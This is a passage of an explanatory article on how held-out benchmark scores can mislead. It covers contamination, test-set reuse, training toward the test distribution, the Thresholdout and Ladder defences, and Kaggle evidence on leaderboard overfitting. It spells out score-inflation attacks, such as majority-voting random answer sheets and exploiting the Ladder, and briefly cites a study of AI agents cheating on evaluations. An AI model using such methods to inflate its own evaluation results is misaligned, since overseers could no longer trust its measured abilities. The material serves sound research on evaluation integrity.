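# Held-Out AI Benchmarks When Developers Train Toward the Test Distribution

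## What does a held-out benchmark score tell us, and how can it mislead?

A machine learning benchmark is a standardised test made up of a fixed set of problems with known answers, a rule for marking responses, and usually a public table that ranks models by score. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and others use them to judge which model is better and how fast the field is progressing. The scores are credible mainly because developers keep the test problems out of the training data, so that a model cannot do well just by memorising the answers. These problems are called a held-out test set.

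Even when the test problems are held out, a developer can train a model on other problems that closely resemble them. Language models can now write such problems cheaply and in bulk, and a model trained on them may score very well on test problems it has never seen. That score is not necessarily misleading, because the model can solve problems of that kind, but readers may draw wrong conclusions from it about how well the model solves other kinds of problems.

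### The test, its source and the claim

Held-out benchmarks took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It set concrete tasks, published data for building models, and measured performance on data the builders had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of the practice, lists four components of a modern benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a training part and an evaluation part, a metric, and a leaderboard. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives the working rule in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: developers may do anything they like with the training set, and performance on the test set decides the ranking. In older benchmarks, everyone used the same training set. Developers of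 language models each assemble their own, largely from the web, and most do not publish it, so the test set is the only data that all competitors still share.

The example here is GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 human-written word problems, with 7,500 for training and about 1,000 for testing. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. A problem in this style might be to work out a baker's takings for a day from selling 14 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at three dollars each.

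Interpreting a GSM8K score involves a held-out test set, a benchmark distribution and a target domain. The test set, S, is the thousand or so problems used to produce the score. The benchmark distribution, D, is the source of those problems, with its topics, formats and templates. For GSM8K, D is every problem the same writers might have produced under the same instructions. The target domain, T, is the wider range of tasks about which the reader wants to draw a conclusion. For a teacher, T might be school mathematics as pupils meet it, with badly worded worksheets and irrelevant numbers. For an employer, it might be everyday calculation at work.

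Only S exists as a file. D is an assumption, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks readers to imagine that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The assumption is now close to official. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a *New Report* on evaluation statistics that separated "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed questions (S) from "generalized accuracy" on the broader universe of similar questions (D). Readers usually care about accuracy on T, which is different from both.

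### Why an untouched test set works

Suppose a developer finishes a model before anyone draws the test problems. The model's accuracy on D is then some fixed number, say 80%, and each problem drawn from D works like the toss of a coin that lands heads four times in five. Over a thousand tosses the share of heads will come out close to 80%. Miller gives the standard error of such a score as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

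where p is the score and n the number of problems. With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000 this comes to about 1.26 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side: about 2.5 points either way, from 77.5% to 82.5%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many problems. HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has only 164, and at 80% its margin is about six points.

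Comparisons between models are less certain than single scores. For two models near 80% on a thousand problems, treating the scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points on the difference. Comparing the models question by question reduces it to about 2.5 points if their results correlate at 0.5, which is why Miller recommends this method. A fair number of announced leads are smaller than two points, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, comes with the warning that a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise.

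All of this depends on three conditions named by Freiesleben and Zezulka. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Miller gives an example in which the second condition fails. The multilingual test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in Thai. Accounting for this correlation raised the standard error in Miller's example from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

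A failure of the first condition does more damage, and the standard error doesn't reveal it. A program that only looks up stored answers to the thousand GSM8K test problems would score 100% on S, but its accuracy on D would be close to zero. With p = 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval is as narrow as possible even though the score is useless as an estimate of accuracy on D. The calculation doesn't take into account how the model was made, so the model's independence from S has to be established separately.

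### Two gaps between the score and the claim

The distance between a published score and the accuracy a reader wants to know splits into two parts:

score on S − accuracy on T = (score on S − accuracy on D) + (accuracy on D − accuracy on T)

This holds by arithmetic, since accuracy on D appears once with each sign and cancels. The split is useful because the two brackets capture different errors. The first contains sampling error and anything that ties the model to the particular problems in S. The second is the transfer gap, which is how much better the model does on the benchmark's kind of problem than on the target domain. For example, a hypothetical model scores 90% on the test, would score 86% on endless fresh problems from the same source, and scores 70% on the target domain. Its test score overstates its accuracy on the target domain by 20 points, with four from the first bracket and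 16 from the second. Keeping S secret or drawing a fresh S can reduce the four-point error but doesn't affect the 16-point transfer gap.

Freiesleben and Zezulka draw nearly the same distinction in terms from psychological testing. Their three conditions secure "internal" validity, which justifies inferring from S to D. Inferring from there to other versions of the task requires "external" validity, which sampling statistics do not help establish.

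The size of the second bracket, the transfer gap, depends on what the reader wants the model to do. If they only want it to solve GSM8K-style problems, T equals D and there is no gap, but the same score may leave a large gap for a reader interested in mathematical reasoning more broadly.

A transfer gap can also exist when nobody has done anything to widen it. The decomposition follows *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided each drop into the effects of tuning to the old test set, the difference between the old and new distributions, and sampling error. Because the models kept almost the same order, and the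 better ones lost less, Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder. Even a careful copy of D was a different distribution, and the difference lowered some models' accuracy by more than ten points.

If the transfer gap were the same for every model, it wouldn't change their ranking, but a gap that varies can. Suppose one model scores 85% on D and 75% on T, and another scores 80% and 78%. The benchmark ranks the first model higher, but the second is better for the reader's purposes. Hardt's essay compares the first to a weaker student who crammed for the exam.

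### Three ways to inflate a score

Contamination is the presence of test items, or copies of them, in the training data. GSM8K's test problems have been on the internet since 2021, so a crawler can collect them without anyone intending it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants) by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them continue past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test problems that were not in its input. Over many runs, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, including the reference answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%.

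Contamination enlarges the first bracket, because it helps with the problems in S and much less with the rest of D, but the size of the effect is difficult to establish. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every reproduced problem as wrong, the ERNIE model's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. That drop reflects the penalty and doesn't measure the inflation. The same figures imply that the model correctly answered about 86% of the problems it had not reproduced, though those may have been in its training data too. A cleaner way to estimate the first bracket is to write new problems of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, and found drops of up to 8 points for some models and little or none for the leading ones of the time.

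Test-set reuse is choosing or tuning models by their repeated scores on the same held-out test set. A team might train fifty versions of a model with slightly different settings, run all fifty on the GSM8K test problems, and publish the best. No test problem has entered the training data, but the best version's score reflects partly skill and partly a lucky fit with those particular problems, and the luck will not carry over to another thousand problems from the same writers. Reuse therefore also enlarges the first bracket, and the excess it causes is called the adaptivity gap. There are theoretical limits on how fast that gap can grow with the number of tries.

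Distribution targeting is deliberate training on data that resembles the benchmark distribution without containing the test items. *TinyGSM* (2023) is an early and entirely open example. It gave a GPT model a grade-school math problem and asked for ten different but similar ones, with solutions written as short programs. Generating 1.8 billion tokens this way cost around $3,600 at the time. A 1.3-billion-parameter model, very small for the field, scored 81.5% on GSM8K after training on such data.

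Training toward the test distribution need not change the first bracket. If the training worked as intended, the small model would do about as well on a fresh thousand problems from D, so its 81.5% is a fair estimate of its accuracy there. Targeting enlarges the second bracket only to the extent that accuracy on T rises less than accuracy on D, which sometimes happens. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues rewrote GSM8K problems, changing the surface story but keeping the structure of the solution. Models trained on benchmark-like synthetic data did substantially worse on the rewritten version.

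A semantic duplicate falls between contamination and targeting. It is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but teaches what is needed to solve it, such as a problem about a florist's roses that takes the same steps as a test problem about a baker's loaves. It adds to the first bracket insofar as it helps with that one test problem. If it also helps with the benchmark's whole style of problem, it raises accuracy on D and may add to the second bracket. The split varies from benchmark to benchmark and has to be measured.

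### Other names for the same practices

The literature has no settled vocabulary, and its terms partly overlap. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for all practices that use knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and they say outright that it is not malpractice. Their term is broader than distribution targeting. It covers including question-and-answer templates in early training data, and also choosing a data mixture by how well trial models score on benchmarks, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. That last practice is hard to classify because it is test-set reuse if the scores come from the test set, but it produces training data that suits the benchmark's whole distribution.

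The term "soft contamination" comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) and means training on semantic duplicates, whether or not anyone intended it, since a large corpus may already contain them. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" for cases where the resulting gains extend to other items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. In the notation above, accuracy rises on D but not on T.

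"Benchmaxxing" is the most loosely defined of the three terms. Thankaraj and colleagues use it for training on synthetic data that is close to the benchmark but contains no test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also excludes test items, using "benchleaking" for cases where they enter training, but broadens the definition to include tuning to a benchmark's answer format and guessing what a grader rewards. In everyday use, the word is an accusation. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk to software engineers, applies it to training for benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. By that definition, a developer who targets a benchmark and produces a model that users like has not benchmaxxed, regardless of what was in the training data.

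Papers also classify test-set reuse differently. In *BAITBENCH*, a study of cheating by AI agents, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) discuss repeated queries to a holdout under evaluation contamination, alongside near-duplicates. Recht and colleagues instead treat training on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it. Both groupings make sense because contamination and reuse each make a model depend on S. It is still useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies. Searching the training data for copies of test items can expose contamination, but it won't show that a team picked the best of fifty scores. It is also little help against distribution targeting, in which the training data by definition contains no test items.

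## How much can repeated testing on the same held-out set inflate scores?

Test-set reuse is the best understood of the three ways to inflate a score, because mathematicians can limit how large its effect could be without knowing anything about the models. On a test of a thousand problems, the worst-case inflation ranges from a few points to nearly the whole scale. It depends less on how many models a team scores than on whether earlier scores influence what the team submits later.

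### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a team settles on k models before anyone draws the n test problems. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the score on S misses the accuracy on D by more than a margin τ:

P(|score on S − accuracy on D| > τ) ≤ 2·exp(−2τ²n).

The team needs all k scores to be right at once. The chance that at least one of them misses is no larger than the sum of the k separate chances (the union bound), so the right-hand side becomes 2k·exp(−2τ²n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, take this bound as their starting point. Setting it equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for τ gives

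τ = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

Take a thousand problems, ten thousand models and δ = 0.05. Then 2k/δ is 400,000, its natural logarithm is 12.9, and τ is √(12.9/2,000), or 0.080. With 95% confidence, every one of the ten thousand scores lies within about 8 points of that model's accuracy on D. For a single model the same formula gives 4.3 points, and for a million models 9.4. The margin grows this slowly because k sits inside a logarithm. (The 4.3 points exceed the 2.5 that Miller's standard error gives for a model at 80%, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold at every accuracy and every sample size.)

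The bound also applies when a team trains fifty versions and publishes the best, as long as it chose all fifty settings without looking at test scores. If every score is within the margin, the highest one is too. The margin for fifty models is 6.2 points, but the typical inflation is smaller. If all fifty had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated errors, the best score would average about 82.8%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which reduces the inflation further.

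Computing the scores differently would not improve much on this, because Blum and Hardt prove that any method's worst-case error in estimating the best model's accuracy is at least on the order of √(log k/n), even for models fixed in advance.

### An attack that uses only the scores

The argument breaks down once a model depends on earlier scores, because the model is then no longer independent of S. A simple attack shows how badly. Imagine a test of n yes/no questions whose correct answers are coin tosses, so that no model can do better than 50% on fresh questions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject proceeds as follows:

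1. Submit k answer sheets filled in at random, and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%. A sheet with 48% becomes a sheet with 52%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the k sheets, and submit the result.

The expected score of that last sheet takes only a few lines to work out. A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 1.58 points for a thousand questions. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After the reversals, then, a sheet is right on any given question with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, or 51.3% here. One such sheet is almost worthless, but the majority vote pools k of them. On any one question, the expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n, while the standard deviation of that number is about √k/2. Dividing the one by the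 other gives the chance that the majority is right:

expected score ≈ Φ(0.8·√(k/n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With k = 400 and n = 1,000 this is Φ(0.50), or 69%. The contestant's true accuracy is still 50%.

For 401 models fixed in advance, the margin would be 7.0 points. The 400 random sheets stay within that margin, but the 401st, assembled from their scores, exceeds it by 12 points. Sixty-four random sheets are enough to inflate the assembled sheet's score by 8 points, the margin the earlier bound allowed for ten thousand fixed models. A thousand random sheets give a score of 79%, and four thousand give 94%.

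*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which founded this line of theory, derives the same constant for an analyst who fits a linear model to pure noise. Blum and Hardt's version of the attack leaves out the answer sheets that score below chance instead of reversing them. This discards half the information, and the score at k = 400 is about 64%, but the inflation still grows as √(k/n).

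Something like this can happen without cheating. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that the vote resembles boosting and other ordinary methods of combining models. A team does roughly the same thing when it tries a few hundred small changes to its training recipe and merges those that raised the test score, although its changes may also include real improvements. The contestant doesn't need to see the questions either, since a program can assign a fixed random answer to each question it receives.

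Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its public scores to five decimal places, but the attack works with scores accurate only to within about 1/√n, or 3 percentage points for a thousand questions. Kaggle protected its contests more effectively by limiting how often a team could submit and basing the final ranking on separate data. Some scoring rules reveal more about the answers than accuracy does. One example is log-loss, which grades the probabilities a contestant assigns to the answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack on a contest scored this way that reached a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard.

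Questions with many possible answers are harder to exploit. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of equally likely answers. They also attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, starting from a model that already classified about 75% of the images correctly. Their best method focused on the model's top few guesses for each image and gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. For a yes/no test of the same size, the formula above gives a gain of 10 points from the same number of queries. A strong starting model also leaves less room for inflation. If a model already solves 90% of GSM8K, its score can rise by at most ten points.

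### The reusable holdout

The attack works because each exact score reveals a little about the answers in S, so an evaluator can defend the test by revealing less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout, its main example of a reusable holdout.

The analyst has full access to a training set but can consult the held-out set only through the algorithm. A query is any function that gives each item a value between 0 and 1. The obvious case is whether a certain model solves the item, and the average of that function is the model's accuracy. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, say four points, and a budget B. The algorithm then runs like this:

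1. Add random noise to T.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and the average on the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by no more than the noisy threshold, with some fresh noise added for each comparison, return the training average.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out average plus noise, subtract one from B, and redraw the noise on T.
5. Once B reaches zero, return nothing more.

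Suppose a model scores 82% on the training set and 81% on the held-out set. The analyst receives the 82% figure and learns only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 95% on the training set and 80% on the held-out set, the analyst receives a figure such as 80.4%, and the budget falls by one.

The random-sheet attack fails against this algorithm. With 10,000 items in each set, a random model's two scores will almost never differ by four points, so the contestant sees only training scores. Reversing and voting based on those scores fits the final model to the training set, so it does well there but stays at 50% on the held-out set. The algorithm reports this discrepancy, which uses one unit of budget.

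### Why privacy prevents overfitting

The proof that this works in general relies on differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists devised to protect individuals in databases. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single item and any set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O].

When ε is 0.01, e^ε is about 1.01, so swapping one item can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 1% of its value. A looser version of the definition adds a tiny probability to the right-hand side.

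A thought experiment shows why privacy leads to generalisation. A team consults S only through a private algorithm and produces a model. If the team replaced one test problem x in S with a fresh problem from D and reran the whole process, x would have no influence on the new model, so that model's chance of solving x would be its expected accuracy on D. Privacy means that the chance in the original run was at most e^ε times as high. Because this holds for every problem in S, the score on S is on average at most e^ε times the accuracy on D, which for ε = 0.01 is a gap of no more than about one percentage point. The lookup program that stores the answers to S does not meet the definition of privacy, because removing x from S completely changes its response to x.

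Dwork and colleagues describe this statement about averages as folklore among specialists. In 2014 they showed that the gap is small with high probability, which an evaluator needs when running thousands of queries on the same set.

Two further properties make the definition suitable for test-set reuse. First, anything an analyst computes from private answers is also private, so the proof needs no assumptions about how the analyst thinks or what models they build. Second, privacy losses add up predictably, and k steps that are each ε-private are kε-private in total. Under the looser definition, the total grows only as about √k when ε is small.

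Thresholdout gets its privacy from noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails. Replacing one of n items changes an average by at most 1/n, so adding noise of scale σ to a single answer makes that answer 1/(σn)-private. With 10,000 items and σ = 0.01, that answer is 0.01-private. Queries that stay below the threshold add almost nothing to the privacy loss, which is 2B/(σn) for the whole session, however many queries the analyst asks.

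### What the theorem guarantees

Let k now be the number of queries, τ the desired accuracy and δ the tolerable chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer from Thresholdout is within τ of the true average on D, until the analyst has asked B queries whose training averages are off by more than τ/2. The condition is that the held-out set has

n ≥ C · (ln(k/δ)/τ²) · min{B, √(B·ln(ln(k/δ)/τ))}

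items, for some constant C. Apart from constants, the factor ln(k/δ)/τ² is what the fixed-model bound already required. The remaining factor is the price of adaptivity, and for large budgets it grows roughly as √B. For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, while the number that catch the analyst overfitting can grow almost as n². Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, a summary for a general audience, gives the rule that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of items.

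The constants in the 2015 proof make the required test set very large. Suppose a test set must answer 10,000 queries to within ten points, with a 5% chance of failure and a budget of only one. If the models were fixed in advance, about 650 items would be enough. With the constants from the proof, the requirement is about two million items. The theorem establishes how the requirement grows, but it gives no guarantee for a benchmark with a thousand problems. Dwork and colleagues say they do not intend the parameter values in the proof for direct use.

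They therefore also ran a simulation with looser settings. It had 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 variables of random noise and a randomly assigned label. Following a common routine, the analyst measured how each variable correlated with the label, kept the variables whose correlations had the same sign and a reasonable size on both sets, and predicted the label by a vote of the 500 with the strongest training correlations. Accuracy on the ordinary held-out set averaged over 63% across 100 runs, when the true figure was 50%. When the analyst used the held-out set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true figure.

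An evaluator could prevent inflated scores by revealing nothing, so Dwork and colleagues ran a second simulation to check whether an analyst could still find real patterns. They shifted 20 of the 10,000 variables slightly toward the correct label, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. Both simulations used a different kind of noise, and less of it, than the proof requires, so they are better evidence for the practical method than for the theorem, and only on artificial data.

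A developer of language models would have to adapt the method, because their training data seldom comes from the benchmark distribution. The method uses the training average only as a first guess, and the proof still holds if the guess comes from any other source, such as scores on a public development set drawn from D.

### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, not answer every query. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm uses this by comparing each new submission with the contestant's displayed score. If the submission is better by more than a set step η, the board shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the displayed score stays the same, and the contestant learns only that the submission did not beat it by more than η.

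The error bound follows from the fixed-model bound by a counting argument. If a contestant's strategy is fixed, everything they submit depends only on the scores they have received, so they can submit no more different models than there are possible score histories. Someone could in principle list all those models before drawing the test problems, so the fixed-model bound applies to the list. When the leaderboard shows exact scores, there are n + 1 possible scores and up to (n + 1)^k histories. The logarithm of the number of histories is proportional to k, which is why the error can grow as √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

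On the Ladder the display can change at most about 1/η times. A history amounts to a note of when the changes happened and what the new scores were, which takes roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits. Balancing the size of the step against the statistical error gives a worst-case error of the order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for the best accuracy so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improves on the exponent by adding noise, and Feldman and colleagues give the resulting rate as log(k)^(3/5)/n^(2/5).

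The rates differ most in how they respond to more submissions:

| How the evaluator releases scores | Worst-case error grows as | Increase when k goes from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, models fixed in advance | √(log k/n) | 1.4 times |
| Exact scores, adaptive submissions | √(k/n) | 10 times, until it nears the top of the scale |
| Noisy scores, adaptive submissions | about k^(1/4)/√n | 3.2 times |
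| Ladder, best score only | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | about 1.1 times |

The Ladder's error bound barely grows with the number of submissions, but it starts higher on small tests because it shrinks only with the cube root of the test size. With a thousand problems and ten thousand submissions, the bound is nearly 40 points even with the best choice of step size.

In practice the Ladder does far better than that. Blum and Hardt built a version that sets its own step, publishing a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. When they attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 items with random labels, Kaggle's usual method soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder showed only a small one. Each time a random submission sets a record, the next record becomes less likely, so the attacker gets only about log k useful pieces of information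 from k attempts.

They also replayed a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 items and the final ranking used 8,400. The Ladder produced nearly the same standings. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three changed places on the public one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Because little overfitting had occurred in this contest, the replay shows that the Ladder would not have harmed the contestants, but it gives little evidence of how much the Ladder would have protected them.

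*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to exploit the Ladder on small samples, using the fact that it publishes a submission's score whenever that score sets a record. The attacker submits one model for each available variable and keeps the variable that caused the last change on the leaderboard. The attacker then tries adding each remaining variable in turn, again keeps the one that caused the last change, and repeats the process. In a simulation with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome and 120 samples, about 40 of which were used for the leaderboard, ten rounds brought the displayed error down to around 0.4. The true error was near 1, the level of a model that always predicts the average.

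The attack takes almost ten thousand submissions, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues assume that the organisers set no limit. It is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, which guarantees almost nothing for 40 samples. But medical competitions often have datasets about that small and cannot collect more data. As a remedy, the same paper proposes LadderBoot, which publishes an average score over random resamples of the leaderboard data, making it harder to see which variable helped. LadderBoot performed better than the Ladder in their simulations.

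### Limits on any method

Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n³ adaptive queries on a held-out set of n items. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to the order of n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. Both results assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The best efficient method is already close to this limit, since adding independent noise to each answer handles about n² queries. For a thousand items, n² is a million, but the theorems only describe how the limit grows with n and don't give an exact number.

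In both proofs, an analyst uses a fingerprinting code to work out which items the evaluator holds. Such codes were originally a scheme for watermarking copies of a film so that a pirated copy could be traced to whoever leaked it. The analyst designs queries so that accurate answers expose the items behind them, and encrypts the queries so that the evaluator learns nothing about D from them. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² queries to expose one item and repeats this until almost none remain hidden. Steinke and Ullman's more efficient code exposes the whole set with about n² queries in total. The analyst can then easily ask a query whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on D.

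An evaluator with unlimited computing power can do better when the items are simple enough. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues described a method that answers exponentially many queries, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible items, which is 2^1,000 for items with 1,000 binary attributes. Steinke and Ullman show that even unlimited computing power doesn't help when each item has about n² binary attributes.

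These are worst cases, in which the analyst knows the true distribution and tries to make the evaluator fail. Ordinary developers do neither, and real competitions have shown much less inflation than the theory allows. The Ladder avoids the limit because it does not give an accurate score for every submission.

In 2019, four years after Thresholdout and the Ladder appeared, Feldman and colleagues wrote that the standard holdout "remains widely used in practice". It is unclear whether any current leaderboard for AI models has adopted either method. Neither could work for many benchmarks, because both require an evaluator who keeps the answers private and controls every scoring run. GSM8K's test answers, for example, are public, so any developer can compute an exact score on them as often as they like.

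## Why did Kaggle leaderboards overfit so little?

In theory, a few thousand well-chosen submissions can push a leaderboard score far above a model's true accuracy. Some Kaggle contests received more than 20,000, yet the leading submissions typically scored within about a point of their leaderboard result on data that had given contestants no feedback. This is probably because the test sets were large, contestants submitted similar models and weren't trying to extract the answers, and prizes depended on a hidden test set. Developers of language models often have neither a large test set nor a hidden one that decides the final ranking.

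### The public and private split

Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Contestants receive all the items, shuffled together and without answers, and submit a prediction for each one. The server scores each submission on both parts but displays only the public score. The private scores, revealed when the contest ends, determine the winners.

This arrangement is a natural experiment. The public part is the test set S, which contestants can tune against for months. The private part is a second sample from the same distribution D. Contestants got no feedback from it, so a model's private score is a fair estimate of its accuracy on D. With a random split, neither part should be harder than the other, so the public score minus the private score estimates the adaptivity gap, apart from sampling error.

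### What 120 competitions showed

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* for 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these contests, 34 used accuracy as the measure, and the researchers examined those 34 at three levels.

At the first level, they plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. Without overfitting, the points should lie near the diagonal. Widespread overfitting would flatten the trend, because later submissions would gain public accuracy without gaining private accuracy. In 33 of the 34 contests, the fitted line ran close to the diagonal. The exception was a contest on robot surface detection, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private test data did not come from a properly random split.

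A speech recognition contest contrasts most sharply with the theory. It received 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public items. On a yes/no test of that size, one attacker with that many submissions could score about 99% while knowing nothing about the subject. But the contest's public scores stayed close to the scores on 155,365 private items.

The second level covered only the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, where tuning should have had the most effect. In two of the four largest contests, these submissions still had nearly the same accuracy on the public and private parts. They did about a point better on the private part in the speech contest, and about a point worse in a contest on predicting insurance purchases, where accuracy was around 55%. Two smaller contests had substantial gaps. One used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so it had far fewer than 4,000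 independent items, and the other had 90 public items.

The third level tested whether chance alone could produce the gaps. Suppose a submission makes 2,000 mistakes on 10,000 test items, of which 3,000 are public. The null model keeps the mistakes fixed and redraws the public-private split at random. The p-value is the probability that a random split produces a gap at least as large as the real one. If nobody had overfitted, and each submission had its own random split, about 5% of the p-values would fall below 0.05, 10% below 0.1, and so on.

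Most of the p-value curves for the four largest contests contained too many small values. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions, then each team's first submission. Adaptation would produce this order, since a team's first submission has had no feedback. But with large test sets, even tiny gaps between public and private accuracy are statistically significant. The insurance contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private items, so the standard error of the gap is about 0.24 points at 55% accuracy. A one-point gap is then four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance but small in practice. The null model is also too strict, because all submissions to a contest share one split, and models built with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Some other contests had nearly uniform p-values, which Roelofs and colleagues take as strong evidence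 that those contests were free of overfitting.

The average public score across a contest's submissions was usually within two points of the average private score, and was below it about as often as above it. Five contests had larger gaps: the three outliers described earlier and two with private test sets of only 209 and 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test items. Results were similar in the other 86 contests, which used different measures, such as the area under the ROC curve, though Kaggle's data did not allow error bars for them.

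The result applies to contests in which anyone who overfits to the public leaderboard risks losing the prize on the private one, whereas a developer who publishes a benchmark score usually faces no second test. The public-private split also cannot reveal a transfer gap, because both parts come from the same source as the contestants' training data.

### When tuning to the leaderboard backfired

Tuning a model to the public leaderboard can lower a contestant's final rank, as happened in the 2014 Higgs boson contest. Close to 2,000 people competed to select the particle collisions that had produced a Higgs boson, using 250,000 simulated collisions supplied by physicists from CERN's ATLAS experiment as training data. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that the team leading the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one.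 The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. When the team's scores were plotted against the share of background (non-Higgs) collisions its model let through, the public score had a sharp peak that was missing from the private score.

The scoring rule probably made this easier. It was roughly s/√b, where s and b are the expected numbers of real Higgs events and background events among those selected. A good entry selected few background events, so a small part of the test data had a large influence on the score. The top ten scores were also close together, so an entry could fall seven places without a large drop in score.

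The winner, Gabor Melis, credited his edge to careful nested cross-validation. In this method, a contestant repeatedly divides the training data, chooses settings on one portion and evaluates them on a separate portion. This gave Melis his own estimate of accuracy, so he didn't need to rely on the leaderboard.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a later review of fifteen years of contests, found an average discrepancy of about 5–10% between public and private scores. This is a percentage of the range of public scores in each contest, not accuracy points. If public scores ran from 40% to 90%, the discrepancy would be 2.5 to 5 points. The calculation ignores the direction of each difference, so random noise adds to the average instead of cancelling out.

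Some of the largest discrepancies in the review come from contests whose private data covered a later period. In the M5 contest, entrants forecast 28 days of Walmart sales. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because this improved their public scores and sales had risen in June in earlier years. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016. Some teams from the public top 100 fell sharply, and others who had left out the multiplier rose by thousands of places. In a contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public scores became nearly perfect while private scores, based on later stock prices, barely improved. Bönisch and Losaria treat both cases as warnings about tuning to a leaderboard. That is fair advice for contestants, but the cases are unreliable measurements of the adaptivity gap because the data had also changed.

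### The rebuilt image benchmarks

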